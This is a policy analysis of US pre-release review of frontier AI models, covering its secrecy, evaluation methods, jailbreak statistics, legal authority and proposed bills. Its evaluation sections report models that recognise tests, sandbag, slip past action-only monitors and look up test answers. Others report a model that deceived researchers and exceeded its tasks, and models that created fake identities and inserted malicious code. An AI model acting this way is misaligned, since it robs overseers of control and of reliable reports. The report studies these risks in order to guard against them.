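Most of the companies that have read the framework are large. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. A start-up that expects to build a covered model has to plan its launch without knowing what officials will ask for, information its biggest competitors already have.

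One reply is that very few companies can build such models, and those companies took part. This reply is fair for expensive general-purpose models but weaker for small, specialised hacking models.

The reply also leaves out companies that don't develop models. Protect Democracy points out that a firm may not know whether a competitor has early access, and that independent programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. If two security companies look for flaws in the same customers' software and one gets a much stronger model a month early, it may win contracts that the other can't, regardless of staff quality.

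Secrecy also makes it hard for outside researchers to help. After the break-in at Hugging Face, independent evaluators published a detailed analysis of how OpenAI's models had behaved. According to the complaint, such researchers can't know whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure. They may therefore repeat officials' work or wrongly assume that officials have covered something.

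Some secrecy is sensible, since details of how officials store an unreleased model could help someone steal it. But the government could remove those details and still publish the deadlines, the protections for companies and the steps for challenging a decision, none of which would help an attacker.

### Who gets to be a trusted partner?

The order gives broad aims for choosing partners but no criteria. When Commerce let selected organisations return to Mythos 5 in June, it published neither their names nor its reasons for choosing them. Conner worries about political favouritism and gives the hypothetical example of the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. Outsiders would have no way of noticing if something like this happened.

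Using customer lists creates a more ordinary bias toward existing customers. A large bank that already buys from OpenAI can easily appear on the company's list, but a rural hospital probably can't, even though section 2 of the order is supposed to help such organisations and the hospital may need the help more.

The government says it withholds the names because customer lists are confidential business information. Naming partners could also show attackers where to get access to a powerful model. These are good reasons to protect the list, but they don't apply to the criteria.

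The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rule might admit companies that run large water systems or maintain widely used software, provided they can keep the model secure and have staff to repair the flaws it finds. An organisation that failed to qualify would then know what to improve. Officials could still hide favouritism behind vague criteria, so they would also need to give reasons for each refusal.

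Under the federation's plan for independent assessors, the federally funded research centres would assess a model, but federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud services in a similar way. Outside assessors check a service before agencies authorise it.

The federation accepts that another step would take time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and government contracts. The centres could save time by testing alongside officials, since a separate two-week assessment would use nearly half of the 30 days.

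They might also find it hard to resist political pressure from above, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already pays for much of their work.

### British testing

The Trump administration also asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American testing was done, but later reversed the request. The order doesn't make clear whether such a request fits the framework. It puts federal access before access by "other trusted partners", and according to Axios, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be such a partner. In October, Conner still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an open question.

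Security is one argument for testing in America first. Every additional organisation with access to an unreleased model could leak it, and officials may want to warn American companies about a new kind of attack before even a close ally learns of it. An ally's testers may also find a problem and publish it before the United States has decided how to respond.

The British institute has far more money than CAISI, and its testers quickly found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. If the British can't start until the Americans finish, either the developer waits longer or the British get less time to test. If each government wanted 30 days, testing one after the other would take 60 days, most of the average gap between OpenAI's recent releases, while testing at the same time would take 30. Each team could also check the other's results while the developer still had time to fix the problems they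 found.

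## What testing before release can and cannot show

Whichever government goes first, its testers do much the same job. They get access to a model, choose which dangers to look for, try to draw out its full abilities, attack its safeguards, compare it with earlier models and report their findings. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an unusually clear example of this work in July 2026, after testing the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Their first published joint tests, in late 2024, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which are both far behind today's best models.

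### One week with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers looked only at hacking, and they could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test, ExploitBench, used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

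The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it six and seven times.

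The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so the scores compare models rather than products. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no human defenders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. That finding is useful to have within a week, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could attack a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

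### What each kind of access allows

Kimi K3 was already on sale, so its testers did not need special access from Moonshot. Testers of an unreleased model can only use what the developer gives them.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Try what any customer could try, with every safeguard on | What the model could do with better tools |
| API | Run thousands of attempts in their own scaffolds | Whether a low score reflects the model or a filter |
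| Version without safeguards | Measure the most the model can do | How hard it would be for a customer to get the same help |
| The safeguards too, with a record of what each one blocked | Attack each layer separately and check repairs | Whether the safeguards would survive a method nobody has tried |
| Weights | Train the model further, study its internal calculations and see how cheaply its refusals come off | How well the provider's own filters work |

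When the export controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the testers. The promise covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, though people could disagree about which models qualify.

Developers can also refuse testing before release, and AISI has no legal power to require it. Anthropic had worked with AISI before but declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

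Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, but they learn less from testing its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, although it helped with attacks on software and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI tested only tricks of wording, which people who run the weights themselves don't need.

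### Getting a model to do its best

If a model fails a hacking test, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not draw it out. Drawing out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, takes a lot of work, partly because results vary so much between scaffolds. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of federal testing, says testers have to experiment to find the best set-up and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see, for example, whether it failed because the question was faulty.

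Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured in a human expert's time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. For its February 2026 estimate, it allowed 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit in The Last Ones. A model that reasons at length may reach such a limit while it is still making progress, and the testers will then underestimate its ability.

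Scores can also be too high because a model found the answer online. CAISI reviewed records of models attempting 40 Cybench challenges and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 looked up the solution online and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded another person's account of the challenge and submitted the answer from it. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it checked. These are 2025 models, but anyone who gives a newer model internet access during a test has to check for the same thing.

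Even a good test soon becomes too easy. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded the new trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A later version of Mythos completed every one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do, so a far more dangerous successor could get the same score.

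The choice of test can also change the answer. AISI's 70 shorter hacking tasks cover separate skills, such as breaking codes and taking programs apart, at four levels of difficulty, The Decoder reported. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, with the lower figure coming from these tasks and the higher one from the long simulated attacks. An official who wanted to know how soon criminals would have a certain ability could get either answer, depending on whether the crime took one skill or a long chain of them.

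### What no failures in 300 attempts means

Testers usually hope to find nothing wrong with a safeguard. Suppose they make 300 attempts to get a model's help with an attack, and its safeguards block every one. If the safeguards really fail with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^300

Statisticians often treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is the one that makes the chance exactly 5%:

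(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model's safeguards hold in all 300 test attempts, their failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, they would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar requests. The true number might be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts can't establish that.

Dividing three by the number of attempts without a failure gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. If each attempt took ten minutes and they ran 100 at once, this would take 208 days. In a 30-day review they could make 432,000 attempts, which would lower the limit to about seven in a million if none failed.

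Long tests allow far fewer attempts. A model that failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what users will later do. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single attempt than to 300 independent ones. The figure of 10,000 applies to a million requests like those in the test, not to a million ordinary conversations, because most users never ask for help with an attack.

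Determined attackers are a different problem because they look for the failures. If a trick works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. They can also improve the trick and share it, and it may then work for everyone. A provider that watches its API might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, but nobody would notice the same attempts on downloaded weights.

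The time that experts need to break a safeguard is often more informative than whether they succeed. The UK government reported that AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

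### Models that recognise a test

This arithmetic doesn't help if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The model could refuse a harmful request in a test and comply with the same request from a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Models do reason about whether their situation is real or simulated. Mythos 5 did so before it attacked real systems that it had wrongly decided were simulated. Reviewers worry about the opposite case, but in both cases the model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does.

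Evidence that a model is dangerous is much harder to dismiss than evidence that it is safe, especially when the question is how the model tends to behave. A model can deliberately fail a hacking test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't fake a successful break-in unless it finds the answer somewhere.

Testers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it is probably being tested, they can discount its good behaviour. In December 2026, AISI reported that this method was becoming less reliable. The latest models solved more hard problems without visible reasoning and were better at controlling what their reasoning revealed when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thought that other methods could not yet fully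 replace visible reasoning.

These findings show what models can do when instructed, not that models on sale are hiding anything. They do mean that a reviewer who reads a model's reasoning and sees nothing suspicious has less reason for confidence than a year ago. Testers can make their tests look more like real work, but they can compare the results with records of actual use only after release.

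### Had federal testers examined Fable 5?

Anthropic said federal testers had examined Fable 5 before it went on sale on 9 June. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the US government, AISI and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

It is less clear which federal office did the work, or when. Anthropic gave no date for CAISI's test of the original safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI "seems to have tested" the model days before Anthropic took it offline on 12 June. The test could therefore have taken place just before or just after the launch.

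CAISI's findings are not public, except for its praise of the safeguards, which Anthropic has passed on. According to Transformer, Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported only in private.

Finding no universal jailbreak in testing did not rule out the method that Amazon's researchers found within days. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one gets it to do a specific task. Anthropic classed Amazon's method as less serious than either, because it only got Fable to do routine defensive work that its filter blocked as a precaution. Fable also showed how to exploit a flaw in one case, but Anthropic got the same demonstration from every other model it tried, including the small and older Haiku 4.5.

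Anthropic went further on launch day, saying that it had tested Fable extensively with hackers and that none had got past the safeguards, according to Semafor. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that AISI got Fable to answer single hacking questions within hours, unless Anthropic was counting only more serious failures. Terms like "successful" and "universal" can make a mixed result sound better than it is.

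Officials would have learned more in June from a report that rated each weakness. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such ratings, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low for added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The developer should not be the only one to make that comparison, and CAISI could check it in a few days.

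### Tests that changed a decision

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, took these details from The Wall Street Journal and added that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

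This is the best evidence that testing before release can work. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so it gave up something valuable. But the testers were OpenAI's own staff, who had the model for as long as they needed. They also tested for honesty and obedience, which the federal hacking test does not directly measure, so a federal review limited to hacking might have found no reason to object.

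OpenAI also runs some of these tests before its own staff start using a model. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block internal use. Government testers usually arrive later, but they have also found flaws in time for developers to fix them. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that took over the agent could have controlled the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

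The UK government says that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Fable and Mythos each list several weaknesses that AISI found. Outside testers are useful partly because they try things that the developer's staff did not think of.

Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was trying to measure. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions came from Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could count these actions only because it had recorded what the models did and someone had read the records.

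### CAISI's staff and money

CAISI has few staff to read the records. AISI has more than three times as many, according to Transformer. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years, which brings its funding for the 2026 financial year to about $15 million.

The government does not appear to have published a current headcount for CAISI, but the budget sets a rough limit on its staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts.

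IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for basic testing and $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that request before Mythos Preview appeared. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

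CAISI is also short of experience. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor resigned within months, according to ABC News, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. CAISI still has respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Fable and Mythos, according to Transformer, and more money would not solve that problem.

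### What testers can learn in 30 days

The Kimi K3 test suggests that a prepared team can measure a model's hacking skill and compare it with earlier models in about a week. If the team had a version without safeguards, it could spend another week trying different scaffolds and more computing power. If the model breaks into the test network, officials know it can do so and can start warning software makers. If it doesn't, they know only that it failed with the scaffolds and computing power the team tried.

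Thirty days is also long enough to find the easier ways past a safeguard, but repairing the safeguard takes longer than finding them. In June, 18 days passed between the export letter and a new filter that Anthropic and the government both accepted. A developer that learned of a similar flaw in the first week of a review could repair it and have officials check the result. If officials found the flaw in the fourth week, either the launch would be delayed or the model would go to partners with the flaw.

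However long a pre-release review lasts, testers can't measure a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, try a scaffold that nobody has written yet, or know which tricks attackers will share after release. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats checks before deployment as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring during use and investigating incidents.

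A provider that hosts its model can keep finding and fixing problems after release. It can search its records for new kinds of misuse, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and tighten a filter the same day it finds a problem. Officials could ask for regular reports on what the provider finds and repeat their own tests when better tools appear. This follow-up makes a modest review before release much more useful, because the review's mistakes are easier to correct.

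A developer can't do any of this for copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Testing before publication therefore matters more for open-weight models, which the federal framework reportedly exempts.

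## Legal authority and other designs for review

A developer that declines review under Executive Order 14409 breaks no law. To make review binding, the government would need legal power to punish a refusal or stop a release. No statute clearly gives it that power, so several members of Congress and some developers have proposed new statutes.

### What the president can do without Congress

The president can tell federal agencies what to do, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on a private company. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed the seizure. Trump could delete the clause in the June order that disclaims licensing, but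 he would still need a statute that allowed him to require licenses.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one possible legal basis for review. It lets the government collect information from industry about supplies for national defence, and Biden relied on that power in 2023 to require developers to report their training plans and test results. The Act also lets the government put its defence orders ahead of a company's other orders and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, during the Covid pandemic, federal emergency managers used the allocation power to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country.

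The act probably supports a duty to report, and perhaps early access for the government, but not a general licensing rule. A government lawyer could argue from the mask case that access to a powerful model is a service, which officials may allocate to defenders before the public. But the act limits control over the general civilian market to materials that are scarce and essential to defence. Masks were scarce in 2020, whereas a hosted model can usually serve one more customer, though the chips it runs on may be in short supply. The allocation power also exists to get supplies to where the country needs them, while a licensing rule would keep dangerous products off the market. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

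Export law can stop a model's weights from going abroad, but it gives the Commerce Department no general power over Americans using a model at home. Whether export law covers foreigners' use of a model over the internet is disputed.

Courts would probably also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. A licensing system for AI built on a 1950 statute would look similar, since it would use an old law in a new way to control a very large industry. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat limits on AI development,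 concludes that an approval system needs new legislation.

The doctrine may be weaker in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied it in that area. That could help the government defend a narrow export order but would help much less with a rule about selling software to Americans.

Even with a clear statute, Congress could have trouble choosing who should run the review. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. The lawyer Ben Rossen, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, concludes that Congress could not protect the leaders of an AI commission from dismissal if they could license training or restrict models. Dean Ball would let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable and have government-supervised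 private technical bodies judge whether a developer meets that standard. This would make it harder for a president to dictate a test result, but the president would still control the officials who act on it.

### Is a model speech?

A licensing statute would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks. Whether a licensing requirement for AI models is a prior restraint depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

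The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion, so the ruling does not bind other judges.

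Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. People can read an algorithm to learn a method, whereas a file of several hundred billion weights mainly determines what a computer calculates. Researchers do study weights and publish them for colleagues, but someone can usually explain a discovery about a model without publishing the whole model.

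Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. The government could defend a rule against releasing models that can break into hospital networks on similar grounds, but not a rule against models that express certain political opinions.

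The case for protecting a model's outputs is stronger. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that people use a model to create, although the model itself has no speech rights. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. A user could argue that a delayed launch interferes with their writing, but a delay does not ban any particular text, and the user can write with another model in the meantime.

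If a court treated release as speech, the details of the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed time, to go to court to keep a film off the screen, and to prove there that the law did not protect it. That court also had to rule promptly. Mark and Scher think a model licence could survive as this kind of administrative prior restraint. They expect a much harder test for secrecy rules that would stop researchers from publishing their findings, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

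### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can also violate the First Amendment without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

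The Court returned to the problem in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, said New York's chief insurance regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it, partly by offering one leniency over unrelated violations. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. They considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the companies, whether the companies perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

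The evidence on these considerations is mixed for the limited launch of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department had used its claimed power against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and OpenAI was openly unhappy about the limits. But OpenAI described the approach as a request, and no public record shows an official threatening to punish a refusal. Messages between officials and developers remain secret and could change this assessment.

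The Rhode Island commission objected to what books contained, and the New York regulator allegedly objected to the NRA's advocacy, but the officials who dealt with OpenAI were worried about hacking. If a court decided that launching a model isn't speech, *Bantam* and *Vullo* would not help the company, however strong the pressure. It would have to argue instead that officials had exceeded their powers, and courts often refuse to review an informal request on that ground.

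Somebody would also have to sue, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch has a strong reason not to. Ball asks who outside the AI companies would have standing, the right to bring such a case. A customer that lost access might qualify, but its case could end when access returned, as Legion's did.

The concern about speech would be greater if officials attached political conditions to a release. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content before letting a company release it. Such a demand would probably be unconstitutional, but secrecy would make it hard to discover.

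### Five designs

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to mandatory approval. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory test with a deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The following month House members introduced two bipartisan bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Illinois has already enacted a requirement to hire auditors.

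| Design and text | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal | Public reasons | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing as a condition of release (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Plan to deploy a model above 10^26 FLOP | Energy Department | None for a test | No special procedure | Not required | Hosted and open-weight models |
| Notice and a wait (OpenAI's proposal) | Planned release of a frontier model | Developer, after CAISI's test | Developer may launch after a deadline | No refusal to appeal | No refusal to explain | Leading developers |
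| Temporary power to block (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing, then federal court | Final orders, with redactions | Models above 10^26 FLOP, including internal use |
| Audits (Illinois SB 315) | Every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer | None | No order to appeal | No blocking decision to explain | Large frontier developers |
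| Incident reports and withdrawal (AI Kill Switch Act) | Serious incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | None for the order | Reconsideration, then federal court | Report to Congress | Hosted models earning $500 million a year |

#### Testing or approval before release

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid a company to deploy an advanced model unless it took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require the model to pass the tests, and it leaves unclear what officials could do about an alarming result. Congress has not enacted it.

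A newer Senate draft would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. They also wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft, which was still under negotiation, would also override state AI laws.

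Anthropic has also asked for binding rules. In June, its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, Quartz reported. Anthropic wants state laws to remain in force unless Congress passes something at least as strict.

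Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes five kinds of regulation, which are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would begin before internal use, so it could apply to a model that customers never get.

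The letter is one company's proposal, and Congress has not enacted it. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would shape the rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can. But whether the safety measures would work is a separate question, and legislators could exempt small developers whose models are well behind the best.

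#### Notice and a wait

Under the notice-and-wait proposal, CAISI would have to test a model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a rule restrains developers only as much as CAISI's capacity allows. With too few testers, the rule would mostly produce unfinished tests.

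The deadline is also an advantage, because officials can't stop a launch by failing to answer. A law could let officials ask a court for more time if the tests found something serious. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to go to court. An AI version would raise fewer free-speech problems than a licence, although judges would need to understand technical evidence quickly.

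#### A temporary power to block

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers the development, deployment and internal use of a model. Before issuing an order, the Commerce Secretary must find that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination.

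Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the secretary must decide by 10 April and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order issued on 10 April could last until 9 July, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. The developer could go to court once the final order was issued, 40 days after it had to stop using or selling the model.

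That is a long wait compared with the average of 72 days between OpenAI's three recent releases. The wait could also create a constitutional problem. The bill lets courts hear, at any time, claims that the power itself violates the Constitution, but it does not clearly allow an early claim that a particular order suppresses speech. If judges treated release as speech, 40 days without court review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*.

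The bill would give developers protections they lacked in June 2026. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This ban covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting deployment, so a developer could argue that it applies to informal requests as well as formal orders.

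The clause has a gap, however. When Commerce acted against Fable and Mythos, it cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use them. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the restriction had nothing to do with an imminent catastrophe. Amazon's discovery of a way past Fable's filter also probably would not have met the bill's trigger, if weaker models could find the same flaws. The new power might therefore be unavailable in the case that persuaded many people Congress should act.

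The FRONTIER Act handles the publication of weights better, because its definition of a "substantial modification" includes releasing a model's weights if that change calls for a new risk assessment. A company that already sold access through an API would then have to publish a new transparency report when it posted the weights, which California law may not require. The bill still wouldn't require officials to examine the weights before release. An emergency order could cover altered copies and models distilled from the original, but it would bind outsiders only if they knew of it and acted with the developer. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could therefore keep using them.

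The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. The bill would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, the bill has no clause linking that override to the new federal duties. A court could therefore strike down the federal disclosure rules but leave the override in place, and states would be unable to enforce their own rules.

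#### Audits

In an audit, outsiders check whether a developer has adequate safety practices and follows them. They can inspect the company's security, its test networks and how managers handle warnings. An audit might find the kind of poorly isolated test network that let models reach the internet in 2026, which a test of a finished model would probably miss.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praises the Illinois audit requirement but expects problems because developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that asks difficult questions may lose customers to one that asks fewer. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted auditing standards, but it doesn't explicitly authorize officials to write detailed rules. Bullock thinks a federal agency would be better able to write them.

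The FRONTIER Act would license verification organisations and require the largest developers to hire one. The Canary Institute's essay estimates that this requirement would cover about five companies. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The bill provides no money for the new office, according to the essay. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

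The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, also relies on audits, but its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. A company that missed either date would face no statutory fine, though it would be embarrassed and might displease officials.

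#### Incident reports and withdrawal

The state laws take a lighter approach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds the audits. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only California's law is in force so far, and none of the three requires a licence to release a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that foreign rules also emphasise published frameworks.

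Published frameworks can be uninformative. Bullock describes xAI's as a barebones document that satisfies California law but explains the company's safety practices only in general terms. The state can punish a developer for failing to publish a framework or for violating the one it published, but it is harder to punish a developer whose framework contains few commitments.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a model switched off after an incident such as the model interfering with a shutdown command, escaping its operator's control, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could also go directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

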